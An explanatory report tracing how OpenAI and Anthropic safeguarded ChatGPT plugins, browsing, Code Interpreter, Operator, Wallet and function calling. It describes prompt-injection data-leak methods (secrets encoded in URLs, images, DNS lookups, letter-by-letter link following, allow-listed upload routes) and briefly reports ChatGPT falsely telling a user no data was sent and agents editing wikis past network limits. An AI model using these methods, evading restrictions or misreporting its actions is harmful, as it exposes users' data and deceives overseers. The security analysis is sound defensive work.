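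The Piedmont Exedra reported that other witnesses described wider changes at OpenAI. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety there, said the company had become less focused on research and more focused on commercial products. She left after learning in late 2024 that OpenAI was dissolving her team. In a recorded deposition, McCauley said OpenAI's directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". This testimony is about how OpenAI was run and is at best indirect evidence about what happened in India.

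David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, addressed whether skipping a review matters if the model turns out to be safe, a question that also applies to the Indian test. He was asked to assume that Altman had released a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model proved safe. One of Microsoft's lawyers objected that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology, and he replied that judging a board's responsibilities did not require that knowledge.

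## What safeguards did OpenAI announce for ChatGPT plugins and browsing?

OpenAI launched plugins on 23 March 2023, six weeks after Microsoft opened its Bing Chat preview. Plugins were services that ChatGPT could call during a conversation. Twelve companies built the first ones, including Expedia, Instacart, OpenTable, Slack and Zapier, and OpenAI ran two more itself, a web browser and a code interpreter. Bing Chat could only search and write, but a plugin could also let ChatGPT place an order or send a message.

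OpenAI initially gave access to a few developers and paying subscribers from a waitlist. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Altman called plugins "very experimental still" and said there was heavy user demand for them.

### How a plugin worked

A company that wanted to offer a plugin needed an API, an interface through which other programs can send requests to its service. It then wrote an OpenAPI specification, which listed the requests the service accepted and the inputs each one needed, and a short file called a manifest. In OpenAI's example of a to-do list app, the manifest contained one name and description for people and another for the model, along with the location of the specification, the login method and a contact address.

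Users chose which plugins to switch on at the start of a conversation, and software added those plugins' documentation to the model's prompt. In the OpenAI forum thread *Where is the compact description of your plugin sourced from?*, a developer quoted the official explanation that this text went into a message "invisible to end users". The model then decided when to call a plugin, based on whether it seemed relevant.

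The description's wording could influence the model because it was part of the prompt. One reply in the same thread advised developers to "max out the descriptions". OpenAI had a policy against irrelevant, unnecessary or deceptive terms and instructions, which developers discussed in another thread, *Plug-in Policies (irrelevant, unnecessary, or deceptive terms or instructions)*. The policy was needed because outside companies wrote text that users never saw and the model might follow.

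The Decoder used the example of someone asking where to stay in Paris for a few nights. A hotel plugin might accept two requests, one to search for rooms and one to book a room.

1. The model sends a search request with the city and dates.
2. The hotel service returns a list of rooms and prices, which software adds to the conversation.
3. The model recommends a room, and the user replies, "Sounds good."
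4. The model takes this as an instruction to book and sends the second request. The service reserves the room and charges the user.

Only the last step, the booking, has a side effect, and a misunderstanding alone could lead to an unwanted one. An attacker might also cause it by hiding an instruction in a hotel's listing, since the plugin would pass that text to the model.

OpenAI distinguished between GET requests, which normally fetch information, and POST requests, which send data for the server to act on, such as the details of a booking. It required developers to "build a user confirmation flow" for POST requests.

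This left the work to each developer, and some were unsure how to do it. In *Implementing User Confirmation Flow in ChatGPT Plugin*, one developer asked for help after adding an input called "user_instruction" to the plugin's specification. The model would have to fill in this input itself, so if it misinterpreted the user, it could presumably fill in the input incorrectly too.

### The risks OpenAI named

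OpenAI wrote that plugins could make safety harder "by taking harmful or unintended actions", and that they could help people who wanted to defraud, mislead or abuse others. It also expected plugins to expand what people used models for, which would raise the risk from mistaken or misaligned actions in new areas. A chatbot connected to Slack, for example, might send a mistaken message to a whole company rather than just give one user a bad answer.

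OpenAI's staff and outside collaborators red-teamed plugins before the launch. Without safeguards, the testers could use plugins to carry out elaborate prompt injections and send spam and scam messages. They also got around safety restrictions and found ways to misuse the data a plugin receives.

Such misuse is possible because each request goes to a server that another company controls. A hotel service needs the user's dates, but the model might also send the reason for the trip, which the company could keep.

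OpenAI said it used these findings to restrict risky behaviour, show users more clearly when a plugin was operating, and decide on a gradual release. It did not describe the attacks or report how often they worked with the safeguards in place. It did, however, name prompt injection on launch day, which Microsoft did not do in its safety document for Bing Chat.

The post also covered effects on society. OpenAI had recently released a working paper which found that models with tools would probably have much greater economic impacts than models without them, and OpenAI expected AI to speed up changes in people's jobs. The company offered to study these effects with outside researchers, but none of the safeguards addressed them.

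### What the limits on browsing blocked

OpenAI's browser could make only GET requests. OpenAI said this excluded "transactional" operations such as submitting forms, which offered more openings for security and safety problems. The WebGPT researchers had worried that a model able to fill in forms might edit Wikipedia to support its own answer. The new browser could not submit a form to save such an edit, log in to an account or post a comment. Software enforced this rule, so it applied even if a malicious page had fooled the model.

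OpenAI also ran the browser in a service isolated from the rest of its infrastructure, so an attacker who used a web page to exploit a flaw in the browser would have a harder time reaching OpenAI's other systems. Isolation could not stop a page from influencing ChatGPT's answer, because the model still had to read the page's text.

OpenAI used Microsoft's Bing for search and said it would "inherit substantial work from Microsoft" on the reliability of sources, as well as a safe mode that kept out problematic content. This probably made ChatGPT less likely to open a bad page. But Bing Chat had used the same search engine and still made up financial figures in Microsoft's own demonstration, so a good source did not guarantee a correct answer.

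Some of the safeguards protected websites. The browser obeyed robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner lists pages that automated visitors should not open, and users saw the message "click failed" if a page was off limits. The browser identified itself to websites as "ChatGPT-User", and OpenAI published the network addresses it used and limited how often it made requests. OpenAI promised to use this identity only when acting for a user, and not for automatic web crawling.

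The Decoder pointed out that publishers could also lose visitors, since people who got their answer in ChatGPT had little reason to open the original page. The only remedy OpenAI offered publishers was to block the browser, although it asked for ideas on how to send readers to the sources.

ChatGPT also cited its sources and showed which sites it had visited. This was the main protection against false answers, and it worked only if people followed the links.

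### Why third-party plugins had different rules

OpenAI limited its own browser to GET requests, but plugins from other companies could use POST requests from the start, subject to the confirmation rule. OpenAI nevertheless called these plugins "a safety-first method of connecting our models to the outside world".

This view is reasonable because a plugin accepts only the requests in its specification, so a misled model can do only what the company chose to offer, whereas a browser that submits forms can do almost anything a person can do online. But the protection plugins offered varied a lot. A flight search plugin was of little use to an attacker, but Zapier's plugin connected ChatGPT to Gmail, Google Sheets and many other applications.

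OpenAI reviewed plugins with automated and human checks before listing them in its store. A reviewer could read the manifest and try the service, but the plugin's developer still ran the server and could change its responses after the review.

OpenAI later built the confirmation step into ChatGPT itself for GPT Actions, a feature that lets customised versions of ChatGPT call outside services. Users quoted the rules in two forum threads, *How to Disable Confirmation Requirement for External Service Calls in Custom GPT* and *This warning will scare some users*. The developer who connects a service can label a request as consequential, and ChatGPT must then ask the user to confirm it every time. If the developer labels the request as not consequential, the user also sees an "always allow" button. Without a label, ChatGPT treats GET requests as not consequential and POST requests as consequential.

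This was more reliable than having every developer invent a confirmation step, but builders still controlled the label. One user complained that the prompts were "totally breaking the voice experience". Another found that builders could set the label to false. That may be sensible for a request that only looks something up, but a builder could also do it for a request that spends money or deletes a file.

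### How a read-only browser can leak data

OpenAI wrote in 2023 that the GET-only rule "reduces (but does not eliminate)" certain risks. Risks remain partly because some websites change something when a visitor merely opens a link, as critics of WebGPT had noted, and partly because the address in a GET request can carry information out.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how such a leak works. An attacker puts an instruction on a page telling the model to open a URL on the attacker's site and to add something private to the end of it, such as the user's email address. The attacker's server logs the full URL, whether or not it sends anything back. The request can also happen in the background, for example when software loads an image, so the user may never notice.

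Plugins increased the amount of private information that could leak. OpenAI published the code for a retrieval plugin, which searched a person's or company's own files, notes and emails. OpenAI wrote that this plugin had no external effects and that the main risk was to privacy and authorisation. That was reasonable for the plugin on its own. But according to one forum user, ChatGPT could have three plugins active and might call another after reading the first one's reply. One plugin could then supply a private email and another could send it out, which would be more dangerous than either plugin alone.

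ChatGPT itself had a similar weakness. Willison (2023) explained in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* that an injected instruction could make it display an image from any server, with private data encoded in the image's address. In December 2023, nine months after the plugin launch, OpenAI began checking whether an image was "safe" before loading it. Willison welcomed the fix but found it a bit odd that OpenAI had not blocked all images from outside sites.

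By January 2026, OpenAI had a more general rule. Its software automatically opens an address only if an independent crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already found that exact address on the public web. The crawler is unlikely to have found an address that an attacker has just made up to contain someone's private data. If it hasn't found the address, the software prompts the model to try another site or shows the user a warning.

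OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites but thought it inadequate, because a trusted site may redirect visitors elsewhere. A strict list would also produce many warnings, and people who see too many warnings learn to click through them.

The newer rule suits the problem much better, though it may not prevent every leak. In principle, an attacker could publish one page for each letter of the alphabet, wait for the crawler to record them all, and have the model spell out a secret by opening the matching pages in order. OpenAI did not claim complete protection. It said that it monitors for ways around the rule, and that the rule does not ensure a page's content is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions to the model.

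### The benefits OpenAI expected

OpenAI wrote that plugins could be "eyes and ears" for a model, giving it information too recent, personal or specific to have been in its training data. It expected this information to reduce invented facts, and references to help people check answers instead of trusting them too much. Plugins could also do things a chatbot could not, such as booking a flight or ordering food.

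OpenAI also thought that models capable of "thorough and interpretable research" might help with scalable alignment, the problem of supervising AI systems on work that people cannot easily check on their own. If a model shows what it read, a person can at least follow how it reached its answer.

The launch post contained no measurements of these benefits, but later results support the claim about false answers. In July 2025, OpenAI reported that its o3 model with browsing answered 95.4% of questions correctly and 4.6% incorrectly on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 factual questions with short answers. OpenAI said these results were better than those it had published for o3 without browsing. Short factual questions are a favourable test for browsing, though, because the answer is often on a web page.

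It is less clear that references keep people from trusting a model too much, since the WebGPT paper warns that citations lend an answer authority.

### How the read-only rule ended

OpenAI dropped the rule in a consumer product on 23 January 2025, 22 months after announcing it. *Introducing Operator* (2025) presented an agent that could fill in forms and order goods on ordinary websites. Operator looked at screenshots of a browser and controlled it with mouse and keyboard actions. It was available at first to Pro subscribers in the United States.

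Axios' *OpenAI's new Operator will do web tasks for you* (2025) describes a demonstration in which a user uploaded a photo of a handwritten grocery list and asked Operator to buy everything from Instacart. ChatGPT had reached Instacart through a plugin in 2023, but Operator used the same website as human customers, so Instacart did not have to build anything for it. OpenAI gave this flexibility as the reason for the design, writing that it "broadens the utility of AI". The launch post did not mention the earlier read-only rule.

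Several safeguards took its place:

- OpenAI trained the model to ask for approval before significant actions, such as submitting an order or sending an email.
- For passwords and payment details, the model was supposed to hand control to the user. Operator took no screenshots while the user typed.
- The model refused some tasks altogether, including banking transactions, buying or selling stocks, and deciding on a job application.
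- On sensitive sites such as email, a "watch mode" paused Operator if the user became inactive or left the page.
- A second model watched the screen for prompt injection and could pause the task.

OpenAI also blocked Operator from visiting some websites associated with harmful or illegal activity.

These safeguards covered more kinds of harm than the GET-only rule, but most were less certain to work. The old browser could not submit forms at all, while Operator could, and its approval step depended on the model correctly identifying when approval was needed. Watch mode did not depend on the model in this way, but it applied only on certain sites. OpenAI acknowledged that many of its safeguards relied on machine learning models, and that making such models resistant to deliberate attacks remained an open research problem.

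In March 2025, OpenAI let selected developers use Operator's model in their own software. It warned that a successful prompt injection could do more damage there, because developers might let the model control a computer outside the browser. In May, OpenAI moved Operator to a version of o3, with the same layers of safeguards (OpenAI, 2025). In July, it merged Operator into ChatGPT agent, which could also run commands and read from connected services such as Google Drive.

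ChatGPT agent kept the read-only rule for its tool for running commands, which could make only GET requests, and only to download images, certain datasets and related information. This was stricter than the 2023 rule, since a general browser could send a GET request to almost any public site. But the agent also had a visual browser that could fill in forms. OpenAI turned off ChatGPT's memory for the agent at launch so that an attacker could not extract stored information about the user. It said it might revisit both restrictions.

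### From asking permission to enforcing it

In September 2025, OpenAI also launched Instant Checkout, which let users make purchases in ChatGPT but required them to agree to each step, according to Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT* (2025). Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026) reports that OpenAI soon moved away from Instant Checkout and by March 2026 had introduced a redesigned feature for finding and comparing products.

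The company returned to payments with ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026, again starting with Pro subscribers in the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises a security check for every purchase. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a method such as a fingerprint or face scan. The card network issues a substitute card number only after this approval, and the agent never receives the real one.

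This check is stronger than Operator's approval step because the payment system enforces it. Even if an agent fails to ask or an attacker has taken it over, it cannot complete a Wallet payment without the user's approval. The user might still approve the wrong thing, and the check does not cover emails or forms that involve no payment.

OpenAI does not expect to keep asking users to approve every purchase. In June 2026, it agreed with Visa to work towards payments without a manual checkout, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). Users would set spending caps, restrict which merchants an agent could use, and decide when it needed approval. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* that OpenAI expects Wallet users eventually to hand over purchases entirely, within limits on spending, product categories or time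 periods. Such limits would cap the loss from a bad purchase, but the user might not learn of it until afterwards.

Companies can also refuse to sell to agents. Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, notes that retailers with defences against automated checkout now have to distinguish the bots they want from the ones they don't. Amazon stops agents from buying on its platform altogether, and United Airlines announced two days before the Wallet launch that it would block them from booking tickets.

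## Why was running code in a sandbox presented as safe?

Code Interpreter, the other plugin that OpenAI ran itself, let ChatGPT write Python programs and run them on a server. A language model working only in text often gets long calculations wrong because it predicts the digits of an answer instead of computing them. A program computes them exactly, if the model writes the right program.

Running code written by a model seems riskier than letting the model read web pages, because a program can delete files, attack other computers or send thousands of messages. OpenAI addressed this risk by running the code in a sandbox.

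### How Code Interpreter worked

Each conversation had a session with temporary disk space. Users could upload files and download the results. According to the newsletter Latent Space, the sandbox accepted files of up to 100 MB and included more than 330 software libraries for tasks such as drawing charts and processing images.

Suppose a café owner uploads a list of five orders and asks which branch has the higher average order value. Leeds had two orders, for £40 and £60. York had three, for £30, £50 and an amount that someone forgot to fill in.

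1. Software saves the file to the session's disk.
2. The model writes a few lines of Python that load the file, group the orders by branch and average the amounts.
3. The server runs the code, which skips the blank and prints 50 for Leeds and 40 for York.
4. Software adds this output to the conversation as text, and the model answers that Leeds has the higher average.
5. The owner asks for a bar chart. The session still holds the data, so the model only has to write the code that draws the chart, and the owner downloads the image.

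OpenAI said its first user studies had found Code Interpreter especially useful for mathematics, data analysis and converting files from one format to another.

### OpenAI's argument for isolation

OpenAI's main concern was that code written by a model might have "unintended side-effects in the real world". It therefore ran the code in an isolated environment behind a firewall, with no internet access, and limited each session's computing resources and duration. A faulty program might crash or fill its temporary disk, but it could not email anyone or damage another company's website.

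Like the browser's read-only rule, these limits applied whether the model made a mistake, the user asked for something malicious or an attacker hid an instruction in an uploaded file. So OpenAI did not have to show that the model would write only harmless code, which would have been much harder.

OpenAI called the lack of internet access an "initial tradeoff" and pointed to third-party plugins for reaching the outside world. *ChatGPT Plugin by E2B* (Tizkova, 2023) soon announced one that let ChatGPT users run any command on a Linux machine with internet access. The machine belonged to E2B, a company that hosts such environments for AI agents, so the plugin didn't put OpenAI's servers at greater risk, but it did expose other servers on the internet to model-written code.

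OpenAI's programme for rewarding people who report security flaws followed the same reasoning. Willison's *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty* quotes a rule that running code inside the sandbox did not count because it was "an intended product feature". Researchers had to show that they had run code outside the sandbox.

Dark Reading's *ChatGPT Exposes Its Instructions, Knowledge & OS Files* reports that Marco Figueroa, who manages a bug bounty programme at Mozilla, could list the system files in ChatGPT's sandbox, move files around and run them. Figueroa called this a design flaw and warned that the information might help someone escape the sandbox. OpenAI replied that it was expected behaviour and that the research contained "technical inaccuracies". OpenAI's position is reasonable as long as the sandbox stays isolated, because looking around inside it then does no harm by itself.

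### Wrong answers and leaked files

Running code in a sandbox does not prevent mistakes in the analysis. If the café owner's program had counted the blank York order as zero, the branch's average would have dropped from £40 to about £27. The program would have run without an error, and the owner might have acted on the result. ChatGPT could show the code, but many of the people who most needed the feature could not read Python.

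Files that users downloaded from the sandbox could also cause harm. Trend Micro's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II* describes how a hidden instruction could start a program that kept running in the background and replaced links in the user's documents with links to phishing sites. The program needed no internet connection, because the user would download the altered document.

OpenAI's safety notes on Code Interpreter did not discuss the privacy of uploaded files. This omission mattered more once ChatGPT could use several tools together. In May 2023, Willison (2023) described a demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. In it, a web page made ChatGPT use one plugin to fetch the user's latest email and another to send a summary to an outside address.

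Uploaded files were exposed in a similar way. Rehberger posted a warning about this on 10 November 2023. Tom's Hardware followed it up, and Windows Central covered it in *ChatGPT's new code interpreting tool could become a hacker's paradise*. OODA Loop's *ChatGPT has a scary security risk after new update* explains that instructions on a hostile page could lead ChatGPT to encode an uploaded file as part of a web address and send it to the attacker's site. The attack worked only if a user with files in the session got ChatGPT to read the hostile page.

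Such an attack could succeed even if the sandbox's firewall worked perfectly. The code only had to read the file and print its contents into the conversation. Another part of ChatGPT could then send them to the attacker's server. In December 2023, OpenAI added an image check that partly blocked one such route.

### Flaws in the isolation itself

OpenAI had described a session as lasting for one conversation, but by November 2023 all of a user's conversations shared a single sandbox. These included conversations with GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that anyone could build. *ChatGPT*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, gives the example of someone who uploads a personal finance spreadsheet to ChatGPT and then opens a stranger's GPT. The GPT could read or overwrite the spreadsheet.

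Rehberger reported the problem to OpenAI early that November. OpenAI confirmed that it was a security flaw but did not answer later questions about its progress, so Rehberger published the details after more than 90 days. Before fixing the flaw in May 2024, OpenAI switched Code Interpreter off by default for newly created GPTs, which reduced the exposure but did not separate the files.

GPT builders had a related problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI's custom ChatGPTs might let users download your uploaded knowledge files* (2023) found that users could obtain the files a builder had supplied as background knowledge. OpenAI did not reply to the outlet, but within days the upload page carried a warning that users could download files if Code Interpreter was on.

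The network block also failed, at least for a time. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) found that the sandbox blocked ordinary connections but still allowed DNS lookups, which translate a website's name into a numerical address. Lookups pass through outside servers, so code could send data out by hiding it in the names it looked up. An undated outside test, *Secrets of the ChatGPT Linux system*, found that lookups did not work, so the gap may not always have existed.

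In Check Point Research's demonstration, a user gave a GPT some laboratory results, and the patient's name and the model's medical assessment were sent to the researchers' server. ChatGPT did not show its usual confirmation prompt, and when the user asked, it replied that the data had not been sent anywhere. The model had treated the sandbox as offline. OpenAI told the researchers that it had already found the underlying problem itself, and it finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026.

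Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why a sandbox has to control both files and the network. If a hijacked agent has network access, it can send out any private files it can read. If it can reach files outside the sandbox, it may be able to escape and give itself network access.

### From no network to allow-lists

The ban on internet access stopped sandboxed code from sending requests, but it never completely kept outside software out. Users could upload extra packages (bundles of ready-made code) and install them by hand. *pip install GPT* (Willison, 2024) describes an easier method by Nico Ritschel, who built a GPT that fetched packages through an outside service. ChatGPT saved the files to the disk that Code Interpreter used, and the model then installed them.

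Anthropic let Claude install packages in its sandbox from the start, in September 2025. Willison found that code in the sandbox could contact only the sites on an allow-list: Anthropic's own services, the code-sharing site GitHub, and the main package libraries for Python and JavaScript.

According to the press report *Claude’s new AI file creation feature ships with deep security risks*, Anthropic warned in its announcement that internet access "may put your data at risk" and told users to monitor chats closely. This advice is hard to follow because a leak can take a fraction of a second and look like part of the task.

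Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* lists firmer protections, including time limits, separate sandboxes for each user and a classifier designed to detect prompt injection and stop the program. Network access is on by default for individual users and off for new Enterprise organisations. The page gives two different defaults for Team plans. Administrators can open the sandbox to almost the whole internet, which Anthropic calls the riskiest option.

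The same page states that turning off the network "eliminates this risk entirely". But according to a note further down, data can still leave through outside services that the user has connected to Claude using the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections.

Even a short allow-list can let data leak. In January 2026, Willison reported an attack on Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks. The security firm PromptArmor noticed that the allow-list included Anthropic's developer API, where anyone with an account can store files. The attack used hidden instructions to make the agent upload the user's files to the attacker's account there. The list did not prevent this because it restricted only which sites the agent could reach. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic later examined leaks along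 permitted routes and changed its designs. The company still favoured fixed limits on files and networks over relying only on permission prompts or the model's judgement.

OpenAI loosened its rule with much less explanation. Willison discovered the change by using ChatGPT and could find no documentation for it (*ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, 2026). Code in the sandbox still could not contact the internet directly, but it could install packages through an intermediary server that OpenAI controlled. A separate tool could download files from the web into the sandbox. Free accounts also had these features.

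The download tool accepted only addresses that had already appeared in the conversation through ChatGPT's browsing tool. Willison tried and failed to make it send out data in a made-up address, but wondered whether a more experienced attacker could succeed. Anthropic used a similar rule for Claude's web-fetching tool, and in July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul had got round it. Paul used a site to persuade Claude to spell out the user's name by following one link per letter. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links it found on fetched pages.

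### Safety evidence or usefulness?

Anthropic recommends that cautious organisations start with network access off, but justifies turning it on by saying that Claude is "most powerful with network access enabled". With access, Claude can install packages, fetch current data and use web services. Anthropic says it red-teamed the feature, but on the page it gives no results and does not argue that the danger has fallen.

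OpenAI also emphasised usefulness when it launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for long office tasks, in July 2026. *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (OpenAI, 2026) promises finished documents and hours of independent work. It mentions that organisations can restrict network access and that a model reviews important actions beforehand, but it cites no tests of these safeguards.

The AI Wire's *Simon Willison's hands-on test of ChatGPT Work* (2026) summarises Willison's finding that the agent's code could apparently contact any site by default, a large change from 2023. Ordinary ChatGPT conversations still blocked outside connections and seemed to have lost even the ability to install packages. Willison also complained that OpenAI had not explained how Work resists prompt injection.

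Anthropic did publish safety evidence for another decision. In August 2026, it moved to let a model approve most actions in its programming agent, Claude Code, instead of asking the user each time. Willison reports that an outside firm made 720 prompt injection attempts against three Claude models in this mode, and none succeeded. He still wanted more independent confirmation and doubted that the mode could stop a malicious package from stealing data.

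New evidence also suggested that restricted networks are hard to build. In September 2026, Willison (2026) discussed research showing that OpenAI's agents had edited public wikis by getting past the restrictions on a network meant mostly for reading.

OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes a stricter, optional setting that limits browsing to stored copies of pages and stops ChatGPT from downloading files for data analysis, although users can still upload their own. OpenAI says the setting is meant for people who handle sensitive data, that it removes some useful features, and that it cannot guarantee that no data will leak. Willison praised the design but pointed out that it implied ChatGPT's normal settings did not reliably protect users against a determined attacker. The setting does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

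## Who became responsible for safe actions once developers could use function calling?

OpenAI could enforce the limits on its browser and sandbox because it ran both. On 13 June 2023, it released function calling, which let companies building software with its API connect GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to any function they had written. These companies ran the functions themselves.

### How function calling worked

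The developer describes each function in JSON Schema, a standard format for stating which inputs a program accepts and what type each one has. One example in OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), which announced the feature, is the request "Email Anya to see if she wants to get coffee next Friday". The developer supplies a function called send_email, which takes an address and a message. Its description might look like this:

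```json
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "description": "Send an email from the user's account",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "to": {"type": "string"},
      "body": {"type": "string"}
    },
    "required": ["to", "body"]
  }
}
```

OpenAI had trained both models to recognise when a request called for a function and to reply with inputs in the right format. For Anya's invitation, the model returns the function name send_email, an address and a draft message. Only the developer's code can send the email, so the developer can add a check before it is sent.

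| Step | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| 1. Write send_email and describe it to the model | Application developer |
| 2. Ask for an email to Anya | User |
| 3. Choose the function and fill in the address and message | The model, as OpenAI trained it |
| 4. Check the address and decide whether to ask the user | Application developer |
| 5. Read the draft and approve or reject it | User, if the application asks |
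| 6. Send the email and report the result to the model | Application developer |

Steps 4 and 5 are optional. If the developer skips them, the email goes out as soon as the model requests it, and OpenAI cannot tell whether anyone approved it.

The schema is a weak check because "to" accepts any text, including an attacker's address in place of Anya's. In 2023 the model also did not always follow the schema. In August 2024, OpenAI introduced a strict setting that forces the inputs to match the schema. A developer who uses this setting can list the permitted addresses in the schema to prevent the model from entering any other.

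The developer can also keep some inputs away from the model. OpenAI now advises developers not to make the model fill in values they already know, and gives the example of a refund function that gets the order number from the application's own code. OpenAI recommends this to make function calls more reliable, but it also prevents a hidden instruction from redirecting the refund to a different order.

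### What OpenAI advised

The announcement discussed the safety of function calling in one paragraph. OpenAI wrote that it had learned a lot from plugins about making tools and models work together safely, but that "there are still open research questions". It linked to a proof of concept in which untrusted data from a tool's output made the model do something unintended. OpenAI said it was working to reduce this and other risks.

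In the meantime, OpenAI told developers that they could protect their applications by using information only from trusted tools and by having the user confirm any action that would affect the outside world, such as a purchase, an email or a public post.

The first piece of advice is hard to follow because a service the developer trusts can still deliver text from strangers. An email service delivers messages from anyone who has the user's address, and search engines and customer support systems also carry text from outsiders. Even a firm's own order database may include delivery notes typed by customers. A developer who followed the advice strictly would have to give up many of the uses that made function calling attractive.

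Asking the user to confirm an action is more practical, because it can catch both attacks and honest misunderstandings. OpenAI had required plugin developers to ask for confirmation before POST requests, but it only recommended this for function calling. OpenAI controlled the ChatGPT interface and could later build a confirmation prompt into it. With function calling, the developer controls the interface, and some applications, such as a program that processes invoices overnight, have no interface and no user available to confirm an action.

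### Was it reasonable to leave this to developers?

Developers know things about their applications that OpenAI does not. Another function in the announcement, get_customers_by_revenue, looks up a company's best customers. It is harmless when a sales manager uses it, but it would leak data if a member of the public could reach it through a support chatbot. OpenAI could not tell the two cases apart from the function's description, which would be the same in both.

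OpenAI reviewed plugins, but those were products for the public. Reviewing every private function at every company that used the API would have been slow and intrusive, and a developer could have changed the code the next day. The developer's code is also a good place for firm rules, since a limit on spending or on recipients holds whatever the model outputs.

This arrangement left developers to work around a flaw that only OpenAI could reduce, because they could not retrain GPT-4 to resist hidden instructions. The announcement also gave no figures for how often the new models followed such instructions, so developers could not easily judge how much protection their applications needed.

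The other weakness is that developers have a reason to skip confirmation, because each prompt interrupts the user and a competing product without prompts will seem smoother. If something goes wrong, much of the harm may fall on the user or on whoever receives the email. OpenAI could have required confirmation for certain actions as a condition of using the API, although it would have had trouble checking that developers complied.

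### Criticism of the rollout

*OpenAI introduces function calling for GPT-4*, a post on LessWrong, compared the new feature with plugins. It listed the safeguards on plugins, including the confirmation rule, the store review and the requirement that a user prompt ChatGPT before it called a plugin. According to the post, "none of these safeguards exist with function calling". OpenAI did not enforce any of them for function calling, but developers could add most of them themselves. Developers could also connect the model to a Python interpreter with no sandbox.

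The post also objected to how quickly the new models would be rolled out. OpenAI would automatically move applications that used the standard model names to the new versions on 27 June, two weeks after the announcement. The post warned that such a "sudden rollout" might bring another surprise like Bing Chat's aggression towards its users.

This criticism is only partly fair. An application that gave the model no functions could not start sending emails after the switch. Developers could also keep the old versions by naming them in their requests, until September 2023 at first and, after an extension, until June 2024. But a new version may behave differently even in ordinary conversation, and OpenAI acknowledged in July that some tasks might get worse even when most of its measurements improved. It also planned to admit many more people from the GPT-4 waitlist over the following weeks, so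 more developers would get the stronger model just as it became easier to connect to tools.

One commenter noted that developers had been building agents on GPT models for a month or two and asked whether function calling did more than streamline that work. Someone replied that the extra training would improve when and how GPT-4 used tools, which could attract many more people to building agents. They added that the team behind AutoGPT, an early agent program, had reportedly seen large gains in accuracy and reliability. Better reliability should reduce accidental actions per task, but it also makes an agent more useful to someone with bad intentions.

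Several of the post's proposals were for work that OpenAI was best placed to do. The company could monitor the API for malicious use, give developers sandboxing tools, and red-team the updated models and publish the results, as it had for the original GPT-4. Developers would still have been in charge of their own functions, but with more help.

### OpenAI names the parties

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, which OpenAI published in December 2023, set out the roles more carefully by distinguishing three parties. The model developer trains the model. The system deployer builds the application around it, connects the tools and provides the interface. The user sets the task. In the email example, the company that wrote send_email is the system deployer.

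"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" describes a hypothetical user outside Japan who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The model developer could have made the model more reliable, and the deployer could have required approval for purchases. The user could have refused to let the assistant buy anything, and even the airline could have insisted that a human consent to the sale. Shavit and colleagues write that, as a result, "every party can arguably cast blame on the other".

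"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems", published by OpenAI in 2023, called for at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. It made no strong recommendation about which one, since that would depend on the setting. If a hospital used an agent for medical diagnosis, more responsibility might fall on the doctor using it. If a company sold the same agent to consumers as a personal diagnostic tool, the company might bear more of it.

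The paper also explains why model developers and deployers have to share testing. An agent may need to take many correct actions in a row, so small error rates add up. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and errors are independent, a 20-step task succeeds only about 82% of the time (0.99^20). The deployer knows how many steps its task needs and can test them. One early customer, for example, separately evaluated the information gathering, calculation and reasoning of an agent that fixed cloud computing problems. Making each step more reliable is largely up to the model developer.

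Shavit and colleagues acknowledged that a model developer could not guarantee to deployers how its model would behave. They also acknowledged that none of the practices in their paper covered protecting agents from attackers who hijack them, which they expected to be a significant challenge. OpenAI had told developers about hostile tool outputs six months earlier, but this paper, its main one on responsibility, did not assign that problem to anyone.

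The paper is also more cautious about confirmation than the June announcement was. Users who must approve many actions have little time to consider each one, so approval can become a "rubber stamp". The paper discusses whether a minimum review time would help, and whether a second AI system could monitor the first, as the LessWrong post had suggested. But a hidden instruction might hijack the monitor too, and using the same model for both jobs could double the running cost, which would tempt deployers competing on price to cut back on monitoring.

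### Responsibility in the developer guides

A late-2024 version of OpenAI's function calling guide told developers, "You are then responsible for handling how the function is executed in your code." The sentence explains how the software works, but it also makes the developer responsible for the safety of each action.

OpenAI's current guide includes sample code that runs a send_email function as soon as the model requests it. Sample code is usually simplified, so this doesn't mean OpenAI recommends sending emails without approval, but developers often start from such examples. The guide's best practices for defining functions are mainly meant to improve accuracy, and include writing clear descriptions and offering the model fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn.

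Other companies' guidance is more direct about safety, but it still leaves developers to implement the safeguards. Microsoft's *Use the functions tool* tells developers never to trust the model's inputs blindly and to require explicit authorisation for high-impact actions. Google's guidance for Android apps, *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, recommends giving the model as few tools and permissions as possible and requiring human approval for all high-impact operations.

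### Consent rules in the Model Context Protocol

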